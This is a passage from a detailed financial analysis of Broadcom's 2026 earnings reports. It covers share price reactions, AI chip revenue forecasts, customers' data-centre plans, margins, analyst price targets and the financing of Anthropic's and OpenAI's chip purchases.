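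The price then drifted down. It closed at $351.19 on 30 September, four weeks after the report (Griffin, 2026, *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Shares Down 2.1%*), and fell to about $344 during the next day's trading. The S&P 500, meanwhile, closed at a record 7,818.93 on 6 October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026), 2% higher than on 2 September. Xinhua attributed the day's rise partly to continued strength in AI companies, so Broadcom was falling behind while investors were still buying other AI shares.

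The last price in the table, from EconoTimes, is 11% below the price before the report. Three months of other news separate the two prices, and the shares had fully recovered before most of the decline, so it would be a mistake to call the drop a delayed reaction to the September forecast.

### The larger fall in June 2026

Broadcom's previous report, on 3 June, caused a much bigger drop. The shares were down 14.5% before the market opened the next day, according to Newsquawk's *Sell-side on Broadcom (AVGO) post-earnings*, a collection of analysts' comments. Duprey puts the full-day fall at 12.6%. The shares were at about $475 before the report, so they lost about $60 each, or roughly $285 billion of market value in total. That was six times the loss at the close on 3 September.

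The results were close to expectations. Newsquawk's summary described revenue as a miss, while MarketBeat's *As Shares Fall, Analyst Are Boosting their Broadcom Price Targets* counted it as a beat. Analysts at KeyBanc, an American bank, called the quarter in line and said software had lifted the total revenue forecast above expectations. The disappointment was about AI chips. MarketBeat reported that AI revenue forecasts for the third quarter and fiscal 2027 fell short of very high expectations.

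The exchange that attracted the most attention was about fiscal 2027. Broadcom had forecast $56 billion of AI revenue for fiscal 2026 and had earned $19 billion of it in the first half, which left $37 billion for the second. It had also forecast more than $100 billion for fiscal 2027, for a total of at least $137 billion over 18 months. Harlan Sur, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked whether the true total was $200 billion or more. Agreeing would have raised the fiscal 2027 forecast by about $63 billion. Hock Tan did not agree, but said Broadcom would "exceed very easily" $100 billion. MarketBeat considered this answer a key reason for the sell-off.

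Benchmark, a brokerage, thought management had added to the fall by acknowledging that Google would use more suppliers for its TPUs. Macquarie, an Australian bank, lowered its rating because it expected Broadcom's market share to "decline meaningfully" in 2027. The fall therefore had at least two plausible causes, and the share price alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Most analysts nevertheless became more optimistic. MarketBeat counted more than ten who raised their price targets, the prices they expect the shares to reach within about a year. Sur raised his from $500 to $580. MarketBeat found only one cut, by UBS, but Newsquawk also lists one by Macquarie, from $513 to $437. If most analysts valued the company more highly after the report, lower long-term estimates probably don't explain the 12.6% fall.

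The trading before the report offers a better explanation for the fall. MarketBeat reported that the shares had gained more than 15% in the preceding seven days, to a record above $475. A 15% rise to $475 starts from about $413, and a 12.6% fall from $475 ends at about $415, so the drop returned the price to about where it had been a week earlier. Benchmark's analysts similarly wrote that the market had measured the report against "an elevated AI semiconductor bar rather than published estimates".

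June's fall also spread further to other chip stocks. Before the market opened, Micron was down 6.5%, AMD 4%, Nvidia 1.1% and a chip-stock fund 4.2%. Investors seem to have taken Broadcom's unchanged forecasts as a sign of conditions across the industry. In September the chip index also opened lower, but Nvidia finished the day higher, which suggests that by the close investors thought the problem was specific to Broadcom.

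### Whether the size of the surprise predicts the move

The table compares three Broadcom reports, including the September 2024 report described earlier, with Nvidia's August 2026 report. Every row shows the change in Broadcom's share price. If share prices responded mainly to the gap between a revenue forecast and the consensus, a larger shortfall would produce a larger fall.

| Report | Revenue forecast against consensus | Change in Broadcom's shares | Main reason reported |
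|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, September 2024 | 0.3% below | nearly −5% (extended trading) | Weak demand for broadband chips |
| Broadcom, June 2026 | Slightly above | −12.6% (next day) | AI forecasts not raised |
| Nvidia, August 2026 | 3.6% above | +4.5% (next day) | Relief about AI spending |
| Broadcom, September 2026 | 0.7% below | −2.7% (next day) | Total revenue forecast below consensus |

Nvidia's report fits the theory, because a large gain followed a large positive surprise. Broadcom's reports contradict it, because its shares fell most after the only forecast that was above the consensus, and least after the one that missed by the widest margin. The results for the quarter just ended don't explain the difference either. Duprey described June's results as a narrow beat similar to September's, yet the fall in June was more than four times as large.

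Two other factors fit the last two Broadcom reports better. The company left its AI forecast for the following year unchanged in June and raised it in September. The shares had also risen sharply before the June report and fallen before the September one. Either factor would make a bigger drop more likely in June, so we can't tell from these two reports which one mattered.

Three reports are too few to establish a pattern. Three price changes can be ranked in six ways, so chance alone would put them in the opposite order to the surprises one time in six. The measurements also differ, because the 2024 figure comes from extended trading and the others from regular closes. The sample isn't random either, since the September 2024 and June 2026 reports received attention because the shares fell, and a report that caused little movement would be less likely to appear in a comparison like this one.

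Duprey provides a longer but less detailed record. Over nine or ten consecutive quarters in which Broadcom beat the consensus, he calculated, its shares fell by an average of 1.9% the next day. June alone accounts for about two-thirds of that average. If Broadcom's shares typically move by about 7% after results, as options prices implied in September, the average of ten such moves would vary by about 2.2 percentage points through chance alone (7 divided by the square root of 10). The average fall of 1.9% is therefore compatible with no tendency to fall.

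A proper test would need dozens of reports, with abnormal returns for each and a record of what investors expected from AI chips. Broadcom publishes four reports a year, so forty would cover ten years. For most of that time AI chips were a small part of its business, and investors would have judged the company mainly on other products.

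## The revenue forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028 and how analysts received them

On the conference call, Hock Tan forecast AI semiconductor revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028, each roughly double the previous year's figure. He also said Broadcom was "very much on target" to earn more than $30 a share in fiscal 2028. Some news reports gave the year for the $30 figure as fiscal 2027, but StatementDog's transcript and Duprey both give 2028. The forecasts for fiscal 2028 were far above analysts' estimates, yet the shares closed lower the next day.

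### How far the forecasts exceeded expectations

Analysts had expected AI revenue of $180 billion in fiscal 2028, according to *Broadcom*, a research note from the Hungarian bank OTP. Broadcom's forecast was 28% higher. iTiger puts the consensus for earnings at about $26.50 a share, and Broadcom's $30 was 13% higher.

The revenue and earnings forecasts are consistent with each other. If revenue from software and non-AI chips stays at the level Broadcom forecast for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026, or about $52 billion a year, $230 billion from AI chips would bring total revenue to $282 billion. At the 66% operating margin forecast for that quarter, and with interest, tax rate and share count unchanged, Broadcom would earn about $31 a share. With the $180 billion in AI chip revenue that analysts expected, the same calculation gives $25.60 a share, close to their average earnings estimate.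 Analysts had therefore expected less profit mainly because they expected lower AI chip sales.

The fiscal 2027 forecast was probably a smaller surprise. Broadcom had already forecast more than $100 billion, and Tan had said in June that it would easily exceed that. Some analysts had hoped for much more. The September figures for the second half of fiscal 2026 and all of fiscal 2027 total $153 billion, less than the $200 billion that Harlan Sur of JPMorgan had suggested in June.

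The annual totals also imply that growth will slow and then speed up again. After the 30% rise that Broadcom forecast for the fourth quarter, growth of about 12% a quarter would bring revenue to $115 billion in fiscal 2027. Reaching $230 billion in fiscal 2028 would then take about 23% a quarter. An investor could reasonably find the fiscal 2027 forecast too low or the fiscal 2028 forecast too high, depending on whether they expected that slowdown.

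Chief financial officer Amie Thuener said Broadcom did not intend to update the two-year forecast every quarter, so investors may wait some time before the company raises or lowers it.

### The customers' deployment plans

Tan supported the forecasts by citing the plans of four customers. Most of these plans are measured in gigawatts of electrical power that the finished data centres will draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

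| Customer | Processor | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google's TPU | 5 gigawatts | 10 more gigawatts |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, then its successor | 1.3 gigawatts | more than 5 gigawatts |
| Meta | Three generations of MTIA | – | 3 gigawatts in total through 2028 |
| Google | TPU | Tens of billions of dollars | Tens of billions of dollars |

Anthropic was already installing one gigawatt in 2026. Tan expected it to become Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027 and OpenAI to become the second largest in 2028, which would move Google down to third at best. Tan gave no gigawatt figure for Google's long-term agreement, which covers future generations of TPUs and networking chips, or any figures for the two customers Broadcom has not named.

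Anthropic's plan had grown since Broadcom's previous forecast. OTP Bank reports that the figure for 2027 rose from 3 gigawatts to 5.

On the call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon estimated that all the customers' plans totaled roughly 10 gigawatts in 2027 and 20 in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for about 6 gigawatts in 2027 and 15 in 2028. Tan agreed that demand came to 30 gigawatts over the two years. Dividing the revenue forecasts by Rasgon's totals gives $11.5 billion per gigawatt in both years.

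At that rate, Anthropic's two extra gigawatts in 2027 would be worth $23 billion, but the new forecast is only $15 billion above $100 billion. Broadcom may have expected well over $100 billion all along, or it may have assumed that some of the planned capacity would arrive late.

Later in the call, Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho, asked how revenue per gigawatt would change with newer processors. Tan gave a much higher figure this time, $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt for Broadcom's products, and said it would stay in that range. Newer chips cost more, but they also use more power, so fewer of them fit into a gigawatt.

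At those prices, 30 gigawatts would bring in $600 billion to $900 billion. Broadcom's forecasts for the two years total $345 billion, enough for only 12 to 17 gigawatts, or about half of the 30. Tan had said that "somewhat less" than 30 gigawatts would probably enter production within the two fiscal years. Either the forecast allows for very long delays, or the higher range includes equipment that Broadcom doesn't sell itself. Tan did not explain the difference.

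### Why shipments and deployments differ

Broadcom generally records revenue when it delivers chips, but a customer can use them only after installing them in servers, connecting them and supplying power. Chips delivered in October 2028 would count toward Broadcom's fiscal 2028 revenue even if the data centre opened in 2029.

Suppose a customer plans to switch on one gigawatt each month in 2028, and Broadcom ships the chips three months ahead. Shipments then run from October 2027 to September 2028, and eleven of the twelve fall in fiscal 2028. If construction takes six months longer and Broadcom delays its shipments to match, they run from April 2028 to March 2029, and only seven fall in fiscal 2028. The customer still buys chips for twelve gigawatts, but Broadcom's fiscal 2028 revenue from it is more than a third lower.

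Tan told Rasgon that, for this reason, the dollar forecast was the best guide. According to CRN, Tan said with "a pretty high degree of confidence" that Broadcom would ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors over the two years, whether or not customers had deployed all 30 gigawatts by then. StatementDog's transcript has "won't ship", but this must be a transcription error, because Tan had just added the two annual forecasts together to get about $350 billion.

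### Limits on chips and buildings

Tan said Broadcom had secured enough supply for both years' forecasts and that demand in fiscal 2027 exceeded what it could supply. The limits concern three things that go into a finished processor:

- **Wafers** are the discs of silicon on which manufacturers such as TSMC make the chips. Few factories can produce the most advanced kinds.
- **Substrates** are the layered bases that connect a chip to the circuit board beneath it. Broadcom plans to start making its own at a factory in Singapore in fiscal 2027.
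- **High-bandwidth memory** consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly.

Customers also need ordinary memory for their servers, which Broadcom does not necessarily supply. A shortage of it can leave finished processors unused.

Broadcom is spending more to ease some of these limits. It forecast capital expenditure of $1.4 billion for the fourth quarter, up from $0.5 billion in the third. Part of that pays for factories that make lasers for optical networks, where Tan said demand was fast outgrowing supply across the industry.

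Data-centre sites are harder for Broadcom to control. Tan said that "land, power and shell", the industry's phrase for a plot, an electricity supply and a finished building, determined when customers could use new capacity. He returned to the subject at a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 September, according to *Broadcom Stock Has Gone Nowhere in 2026 Despite Doubling AI Revenue* (Asuncion, 2026). Some sites have electricity but no building to house the chips, and customers must start construction now to have buildings ready for 2028. Customers can't speed up permits or construction by ordering more equipment.

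### Whether the outlook was too cautious

Several analysts asked about these limits to find out how much higher revenue could go. Tan told Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" in fiscal 2027 but was unsure customers would deploy the chips on time. He said the company would raise the forecast if it could obtain more supply. The same reasoning applied to fiscal 2028.

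Will Stein of Truist asked how much the outlook already allowed for delays at data-centre sites. Tan said Broadcom checked each customer's land, power and buildings before assuming an order would go ahead, and had reflected this in the forecast. Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked whether sites were the largest constraint. Tan said they were more than a big concern, but that chips, substrates and memory could each become the bottleneck at different times.

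These answers and Broadcom's recent record of beating its quarterly guidance support the view that the forecast is cautious. But Broadcom makes those quarterly forecasts about three months ahead, when customers have already placed most of their orders and finished many of the buildings. The record is much weaker evidence for a forecast that runs to October 2028.

In the most sceptical question, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked why Google wasn't buying more from Broadcom when it was still telling investors that it lacked computing capacity. Arya also pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI often rely on cloud companies for buildings and power, and asked whether the cloud companies might insist on other chips. Tan conceded that the two labs used other companies' cloud services for now, but expected them to run their own data centres and choose their own processors. Tan did not explain why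 Google wasn't buying more.

### What the share price implied

The share price gives a rough idea of how much of the fiscal 2028 forecast investors had priced in. If they require a return of 10% a year, shares that cost $367.24 on 2 September 2026 must be worth about $444 in September 2028 (367.24 × 1.1 × 1.1). If Broadcom earns $30 a share in fiscal 2028, that price would be about 15 times that year's earnings per share. This excludes dividends, which add only about 0.7% a year.

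A multiple of 15 is low for a company whose AI revenue is doubling each year. Asuncion reports that Broadcom traded at about 21 times its expected profit for the next twelve months, compared with 19 for Nvidia, 41 for Marvell and 46 for AMD. Investors may have expected Broadcom's growth to slow sharply after fiscal 2028, or they may have doubted that it would earn $30 a share.

The table shows the effect of lower earnings. The second column shows the AI revenue that would produce each earnings figure, estimated from the earlier assumptions. The last column shows what the shares would be worth in September 2026 if investors paid 15 times earnings two years later.

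| Fiscal 2028 earnings per share | AI revenue required | Multiple implied by $367.24 | Value at 15 times profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | about $219 billion | 14.8 | $372 |
| $25 | about $174 billion | 17.8 | $310 |
| $20 | about $130 billion | 22.2 | $248 |

If Broadcom earned $20 a share, its AI revenue would grow only 13% after reaching $115 billion in fiscal 2027. An investor who expected this would have to believe that others would still pay 22 times earnings for a company that had almost stopped growing. At 15 times earnings, the shares would be worth a third less than before the report.

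A buyer who expected $22 a share and a multiple of 20 would have paid almost the same as one who expected $30 and a multiple of 15. Broadcom's forecast of more than $30 would be good news to the first buyer if they believed it, but would barely change the second buyer's valuation.

### The sceptics' case

Doubts about Broadcom's later years predated the report. Wheatley (2026), in *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips*, calculated that after the evening's decline the shares were up only 6% for the year, compared with 12% for the S&P 500. AI revenue had more than tripled over the previous twelve months.

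The forecasts depend heavily on two customers. Anthropic and OpenAI account for about three-quarters of the gigawatts that Rasgon counted for 2028, and both need outside financing to pay for their chips. If Anthropic took 5 gigawatts that year instead of 10, Broadcom's revenue would be about $58 billion lower at Rasgon's rate. Earnings would fall from about $31 a share to $25, which is below the consensus from before the report. Tan told analysts, "I'm so glad we have only six customers to deal with," and presented the small number as an advantage for planning.

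Companies large enough to buy several gigawatts of chips may also be able to design more of them themselves. Barchart reports that Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson, an American investment bank, described Broadcom as standing on a "shrinking iceberg" because he expected its largest customers to take over more design work within a few years. That could reduce suppliers' margins, and Luria concluded that Broadcom did not deserve a higher valuation than Nvidia.

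The main evidence for this argument concerns Google. In June, Macquarie predicted that Broadcom's share of Google's custom-chip revenue would fall from about 95% in 2026 to 80% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, according to TIKR's *Broadcom Stock*. It expected MediaTek to take a larger part of the work and Google to do more itself.

Investors take this risk seriously. Broadcom's shares fell 4.6% on 19 August, the day Marvell disclosed its agreement with Google. They fell less after the September results. Bank of America argued that Marvell would make only supporting chips that attach to the TPU, while Broadcom would make the main processor, but Asuncion notes that this is not settled.

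If Broadcom's share of Google's spending on custom chips fell from 95% to 65% over the two years, its revenue from Google would still grow as long as that spending rose by more than 46%. If the spending doubled, Broadcom's revenue from Google would increase by 37%.

Tan answered the sceptics mainly with technical arguments. On the call, he said Broadcom was already shipping its version of Google's latest processor, TPU 8i, ahead of MediaTek's version, 8t, although work on the 8t had started earlier. He also cited Broadcom's experience with fast connections between chips and with advanced packaging. At the Goldman Sachs conference, he said the current generation joins four pieces of silicon in one package and that Broadcom was working toward eight.

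The head start suggests that these processors are difficult to develop, but it covers one generation, and MediaTek will have more experience when it competes for the next. The agreement with Google offers stronger protection because it runs to 2031, but Google can still buy from other suppliers during that time, as its deal with Marvell showed.

Anthropic's growth makes Broadcom less dependent on Google's own purchases, but not on Google's chip designs. The five gigawatts that Anthropic plans to deploy in 2027 will use the TPU 8i, which Broadcom developed with Google. If Google gave a later TPU to MediaTek and Anthropic adopted it, Broadcom could lose orders from both companies. Orders from OpenAI and Meta do not carry this risk because their processors are not versions of the TPU.

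### Analysts' ratings and price targets

Most analysts remained positive after the report. On 30 September, Google Finance's *Broadcom Inc* listed 27 buy, three hold and no sell ratings. Price targets ranged from $350 at D.A. Davidson to $630 at Baird, with an average of $519.

Macquarie, which had downgraded the shares in June because of Google, raised its rating to buy on 3 September. Larger orders from Anthropic and OpenAI could make up for a loss of Google's business, so Macquarie may still have held its June view of Google.

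The table compares June and September targets for 13 firms. The June figures come from Google Finance, Newsquawk, MarketBeat and the Miami Herald.

| Firm | June target | September target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt | $500 | $600 | +$100 |
| DBS | $390 | $470 | +$80 |
| Macquarie | $437 | $490 | +$53 |
| Bernstein | $550 | $575 | +$25 |
| Citi | $500 | $515 | +$15 |
| JPMorgan | $580 | $580 | 0 |
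| KeyBanc | $575 | $575 | 0 |
| Mizuho | $530 | $530 | 0 |
| Susquehanna | $490 | $490 | 0 |
| RBC | $400 | $400 | 0 |
| UBS | $485 | $470 | −$15 |
| TD Cowen | $500 | $475 | −$25 |
| D.A. Davidson | $400 | $350 | −$50 |

Some of these changes may have come between the two reports. Rosenblatt and Bernstein raised their targets on 3 September, according to Edgeman's *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Given New $600.00 Price Target at Rosenblatt Securities* (2026) and *BERNSTEIN RESEARCH stuft Broadcom auf 'Outperform'* (2026).

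The average of the 13 price targets rose from $487 to $502, or about 3%. Broadcom had just forecast fiscal 2028 earnings 13% above the consensus, so analysts who accepted the forecast and valued each dollar of profit as before would have raised their targets by about 13%. Many must have doubted the forecast, applied a lower multiple or based their targets on an earlier year's profit.

Part of the increase may reflect the passage of time. A target set in September refers to a date three months later than one set in June. If an analyst expects the shares' value to grow by 10% a year, those three months add 2.4% to the target.

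Targets can also rise while the share price falls because a target usually describes the outcome the analyst considers most likely, while the price also reflects bad outcomes. Suppose investors see a 60% chance that Broadcom will meet its plans and be worth $520 a share in a year, and a 40% chance that it will fail and be worth $240. The weighted average is $408, so investors who require a 10% return would pay $371 today.

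Now suppose a new forecast raises the value of success to $540, but the call also makes investors more worried about a few customers' ability to pay, so they lower their estimate of the chance of success to 52%. The weighted average drops to $396 and the price falls 3% to $360. An analyst who still thinks success is more likely raises the price target from $520 to $540 the same day.

Investors did not share the forecasts in the published price targets. Broadcom's shares closed at $351 on 30 September. Investors who required a 10% return and were confident that the shares would reach the average target of $519 within a year would have paid about $472.

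## Falling gross margin and steady operating margin

Broadcom expected a gross margin of about 73% in the fourth quarter, down from 75% in the third and 78% a year earlier. It expected an operating margin of about 66%, the same as a year earlier but almost two percentage points below the third quarter's record. The table shows both non-GAAP margins, calculated from the accounts Broadcom published with its results and from the forecast on the call.

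| Quarter | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating costs | Operating costs as a share of revenue | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, fiscal 2025 | $16.0 billion | 78.4% | $2.04 billion | 12.8% | 65.5% |
| Fourth, fiscal 2025 | $18.0 billion | 78% | about $2.2 billion | 12% | 66% |
| First, fiscal 2026 | $19.3 billion | 77.0% | $2.04 billion | 10.6% | 66.4% |
| Second, fiscal 2026 | $22.2 billion | 77.1% | $2.18 billion | 9.8% | 67.3% |
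| Third, fiscal 2026 | $29.6 billion | 75.0% | $2.10 billion | 7.1% | 67.9% |
| Fourth, fiscal 2026 (forecast) | $34.8 billion | 73% | about $2.4 billion | 7% | 66% |

Broadcom's gross margin falls five percentage points between the fourth quarter of fiscal 2025 and the forecast for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026. Operating costs (research, sales and administration) fall from 12% of revenue to 7%, so operating margin holds steady.

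### Why gross margin falls

Software's share of Broadcom's revenue fell from 43% to 30% over the year to the third quarter, which accounts for the whole decline in the company's gross margin. The software division's gross margin was 94% in the third quarter, because another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make. The chip division's was about 67%, and growth rates that Thuener gave on the call imply that it was about the same a year earlier.

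More recently, the chips themselves have become less profitable. Kirsten Spears, Thuener's predecessor, put the chip division's gross margin at about 70% in the second quarter, according to VectorShift's transcript of the June call. It fell to 67% in the third quarter, which lowered Broadcom's overall gross margin by about 1.7 percentage points. Chips' growing share of revenue lowered the overall margin by another 0.7 points, while a higher software margin raised it by 0.3.

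Spears had predicted in June that the mix of chips and software would lower gross margin, and said this did "not represent a structural change in semiconductor margin". The mix accounts for only about a third of the decline that followed. When Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank asked about the chips, Spears acknowledged that XPUs have lower margins than Broadcom's other products and that AI networking has "very rich margins".

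Broadcom doesn't publish a gross margin for XPUs, but its results allow an estimate. Chip revenue grew by about $5.8 billion from the second quarter to the third, nearly all of it from XPUs. The chip division's gross profit grew by about $3.5 billion, or 61 cents for each added dollar of sales. If margins on other chips didn't change, XPUs have a gross margin of roughly 60%.

Gross margin is falling partly because Broadcom packages high-bandwidth memory with its XPUs, and each generation needs more of it. Suppose a processor sells for $10,000 and costs $3,500 to make, for a gross margin of 65%. The next version contains an extra $2,000 of memory, and Broadcom passes that cost on to the customer without a markup. The price rises to $12,000 and the cost to $5,500. Broadcom still earns $6,500 on each processor, but its gross margin drops to 54%. Broadcom hasn't said how much it marks up memory.

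Investors had earlier expected margins to fall for another reason. In December 2025, according to MarketBeat, Broadcom planned to deliver complete AI systems containing other companies' components, which would add to both revenue and costs. Tan and Spears said in June that Broadcom would sell only chips.

### Why operating margin has held

Designing a chip costs about the same whether the customer buys 100,000 or a million, and Broadcom doesn't need a large sales force to serve six XPU customers. Its revenue grew 86% in the year to the third quarter, while its operating costs grew only 2.5%. Research spending rose 5%, and sales and administrative costs fell 4%.

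Share-based pay, which these figures leave out, doesn't hide rising costs. With it included, operating costs fell by 5% over the same period.

According to StatementDog's transcript, the chip division's operating costs grew by 22% to $1.2 billion, so given the company's total, the software division must have cut its own by roughly $0.15 billion. Broadcom can't cut software costs indefinitely. If they stopped falling while chip costs kept rising at the same rate, total operating costs would grow by about 13% a year, still far more slowly than the revenue in Broadcom's forecasts.

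### Profit from each added dollar of sales

Broadcom's forecast implies that operating profit will rise by $2.9 billion on $5.2 billion of additional revenue, or 55 cents per added dollar, down from 70 cents in the previous quarter.

| Change from the previous quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +$7.40 billion | +$5.21 billion |
| Gross profit | +$5.08 billion | +$3.21 billion |
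| Operating costs | −$0.09 billion | +$0.34 billion |
| Operating profit | +$5.17 billion | +$2.87 billion |
| Operating profit per added dollar of revenue | 70 cents | 55 cents |

About half of the 15-cent drop comes from lower gross profit on the added sales. The other half comes from operating costs, which fell slightly in the third quarter and would rise by about 16% in the fourth.

These figures are approximate because the forecast is rounded. An operating margin of "approximately 66%" could be anywhere from 65.5% to 66.5%, and the revenue forecast is rounded too, so the profit per added dollar is between 52 and 59 cents. The estimate for operating costs is even less certain because it is the difference between two rounded margins, and costs could be anywhere from almost unchanged to a third higher.

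Broadcom may also beat the forecast, as it did in the third quarter. In June it forecast a gross margin of 74% and an operating margin of 67%, and both came in about one point higher. Those forecasts implied 66 cents of profit per added dollar, and Broadcom achieved 70 cents. If it beats its fourth-quarter operating margin forecast by as much, it will make 61 cents per added dollar.

Most of the remaining difference comes from software. Its revenue rose by about $1.55 billion in the third quarter while its costs fell, so it added about $1.7 billion to operating profit. Without software, Broadcom earned about 60 cents on each added dollar of chip sales. Software adds nothing to growth in the fourth-quarter forecast, so the 55 cents comes almost entirely from chips. The profit on each added dollar of chip sales therefore falls by about five cents, and rounding could explain most of that.

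### The dispute over which margin matters

On the September call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked Thuener how XPUs and rising memory costs would affect gross margin in fiscal 2027 and 2028. Thuener first corrected the chip division's gross margin to 67%, from the 76% she had given earlier. The 76% figure could not have been right, since margins of 76% for chips and 94% for software can't average 75%. The chip margin had fallen by about three points since the second quarter, but an analyst who believed the first figure would have thought it had risen by six.

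Thuener then repeated that XPUs and memory were lowering gross margin but declined to forecast it beyond the next quarter. Tan, who had just forecast AI revenue for two full years, told analysts to "stop focusing on gross margin" and look at operating margin. He expected Broadcom to sustain its operating margin because revenue was growing much faster than operating costs.

Tan's argument is strongest in dollar terms. INDmoney calculated that gross profit would grow by about 14.5% in the fourth quarter despite the lower margin. A company that turned down XPU orders to protect its gross margin would earn less. Memory passed on at cost lowers the margin percentage without reducing gross profit.

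But memory also lowers operating margin, for the same reason. Investors can't tell from either margin whether XPUs have become less profitable because they contain more memory, which is harmless, or because a large customer negotiated a lower price. A 5% price cut on the fourth quarter's AI chips would reduce profit by $1.1 billion. Investors would need to know the profit on each processor to tell the two causes apart, and Broadcom doesn't disclose it.

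Operating costs dropped from 12.8% of revenue to 7.1%, which helped offset a large fall in gross margin. Even if they dropped to zero, they could offset only another seven points. XPUs have a gross margin of about 60%, so selling more of them lowers an operating margin of 66% even if it adds no operating costs.

The next table shows the estimated operating margin if AI revenue reaches the $230 billion that Tan forecast for fiscal 2028 while other sales and their profitability stay at fourth-quarter levels. The higher gross margin of 65% assumes that networking keeps its current share of AI sales, as Tan expected, and has a gross margin of nearly 80%.

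| Operating costs | Added AI sales have a 60% gross margin | Added AI sales have a 65% gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged from the fourth quarter's annual rate | 63.0% | 65.5% |
| Growing by 20% a year | 61.4% | 64.0% |

None of these combinations quite sustains 66%. They give earnings of about $29 to $31 a share, if interest, tax and share count don't change. Broadcom would meet its target of more than $30 with the higher gross margin and narrowly miss it with the lower one. Sales volume matters more, since the $180 billion of AI revenue that analysts had expected would produce earnings of only about $26 a share.

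A slowdown in AI sales would affect profit more than margins. If Broadcom's fourth-quarter AI chip sales were $5 billion below its forecast, and the lost sales had a gross margin of 60%, operating profit would be $3 billion, or 13%, lower. But an investor who followed Tan's advice and watched only operating margin would see it rise to about 67%, because software would make up more of the remaining revenue.

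The damage would be greater if Broadcom had already spent money on growth that didn't arrive. Its inventory doubled to $4.5 billion between November 2025 and August 2026, and it might have to write down parts made for one customer's design. It is also building factories, and it will record their cost gradually as depreciation even if they are partly idle.

### Whether margins explain the fall in the shares

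Several commentators mentioned margins after the September report, but few presented them as a main cause of the fall. INDmoney came closest, reporting that investors had expected a fourth-quarter operating margin of about 66.5% and arguing that the lower forecast helped prevent "a clean victory". The half-point gap is worth $0.17 billion of profit on forecast revenue, or about three cents a share, and could be due to rounding alone.

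Briefing.com's *Broadcom AI Bonanza Keeps Growing, But AVGO Investors Want More* described "an emerging margin trade-off" but attributed the stock's fall mainly to high expectations. Rooprai reported the 66% forecast without connecting it to the share price, and linked the weak revenue forecast to competition. Wheatley also blamed the revenue forecast.

Investors had reason to watch gross margin. Hours before the results came out, the broker XTB (2026) said the best outcome for the shares would include a gross margin holding near 74%. It warned that if the margin fell further and Broadcom became more involved in financing customers, attention could turn to the cost and quality of the company's growth. Broadcom forecast a gross margin of 73%, a percentage point below that level.

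Some commentators also cited margins to explain earlier falls in Broadcom's share price. MarketBeat called the gross margin forecast the "primary issue" in the sell-off after the December 2025 results, although Broadcom had predicted a decline of only one point. In June 2026 Broadcom predicted a larger decline, from 77.1% to 74%, and *Story Stocks*, Briefing.com's commentary on share price moves, suggested that this "maybe" concerned investors. But Reuters' *Broadcom's sales and AI chip forecast comes in below expectations, shares tumble* (2026) attributed the June fall to second-quarter revenue and the unchanged forecast for 2027. By September, investors had heard twice that XPUs would lower gross margin, so another decline was less of a surprise.

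The 73% gross margin forecast can't have caused the first fall in Broadcom's shares on 2 September, because they dropped before the call on which Thuener gave it. The earlier press release forecast operating margin but not gross margin. The gross margin forecast could have contributed to the later falls. Thuener gave it after Tan's forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028, and the shares lost their gains later that evening. But by then analysts were also asking about customer financing and data-centre delays, so the forecast's effect can't be isolated from the price movements.

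If investors had lowered their expected operating margin for every future year from 66% to 64.2% and left their revenue forecasts unchanged, that alone would explain the 2.7% loss at the next day's close. The estimates for fiscal 2028 make such a revision plausible, but no published survey or set of analysts' forecasts shows that investors made it.

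## How Anthropic and OpenAI finance their chips, and the risk Broadcom takes

Broadcom's forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028 depend on Anthropic and OpenAI buying more chips than either can pay for with its own cash, so Broadcom helps them borrow. Outside investors buy the equipment and rent it to Anthropic or OpenAI, and Broadcom promises to repay most of the investors' loans if the lab stops paying. In June 2026, Broadcom took on up to $29 billion of this risk for about one gigawatt of equipment. The two labs planned to install roughly 21 more gigawatts in 2027 and 2028.

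### Why the labs need outside money

A lab has to pay for chips when they arrive, but earns revenue from them over several years. Google and Meta can cover that gap with profits from their other businesses. Tan said on the September call that four of Broadcom's six XPU customers were secure enough to fund their own purchases, and that Broadcom was arranging finance only for Anthropic and OpenAI. Thuener said the aim was to "bridge the gap between their current cash flow" and their large upfront investments.

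Renting lets a lab spread the cost of equipment over time. For example, a lab that paid off $35 billion of equipment in five equal annual instalments at 6% interest would pay about $8.3 billion a year, and could cover part of that with revenue from the equipment.

Broadcom (2026) announced the AI XPV Platform on 9 June together with Apollo and Blackstone, two American investment firms that each manage more than $1 trillion. The platform is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for AI labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. It is a framework for separate deals, or tranches, and the investors committed money only to the first. Thuener said later tranches would have different terms to suit each lab and its investors.

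### How the first $35 billion works

The first tranche pays for equipment that Anthropic began installing in mid-2026. It works as follows:

1. Atlas SP Partners, a unit of Apollo, set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own this equipment and owe this debt.
2. Apollo, Blackstone and other investors supply the money, mostly by buying the vehicle's notes, which are a form of loan. According to Apollo (2026), the vehicle draws the money over several years.
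3. The vehicle buys racks of servers built around Broadcom's chips. Broadcom receives its money and records its revenue when the chips are delivered, without waiting for Anthropic to pay rent.
4. Anthropic installs the racks at sites run with Fluidstack, a data-centre company, and pays the vehicle rent for five years.
5. The vehicle uses the rent to pay interest and repay the notes. The racks serve as collateral, so if Anthropic stops paying, the investors can recover money by selling them.

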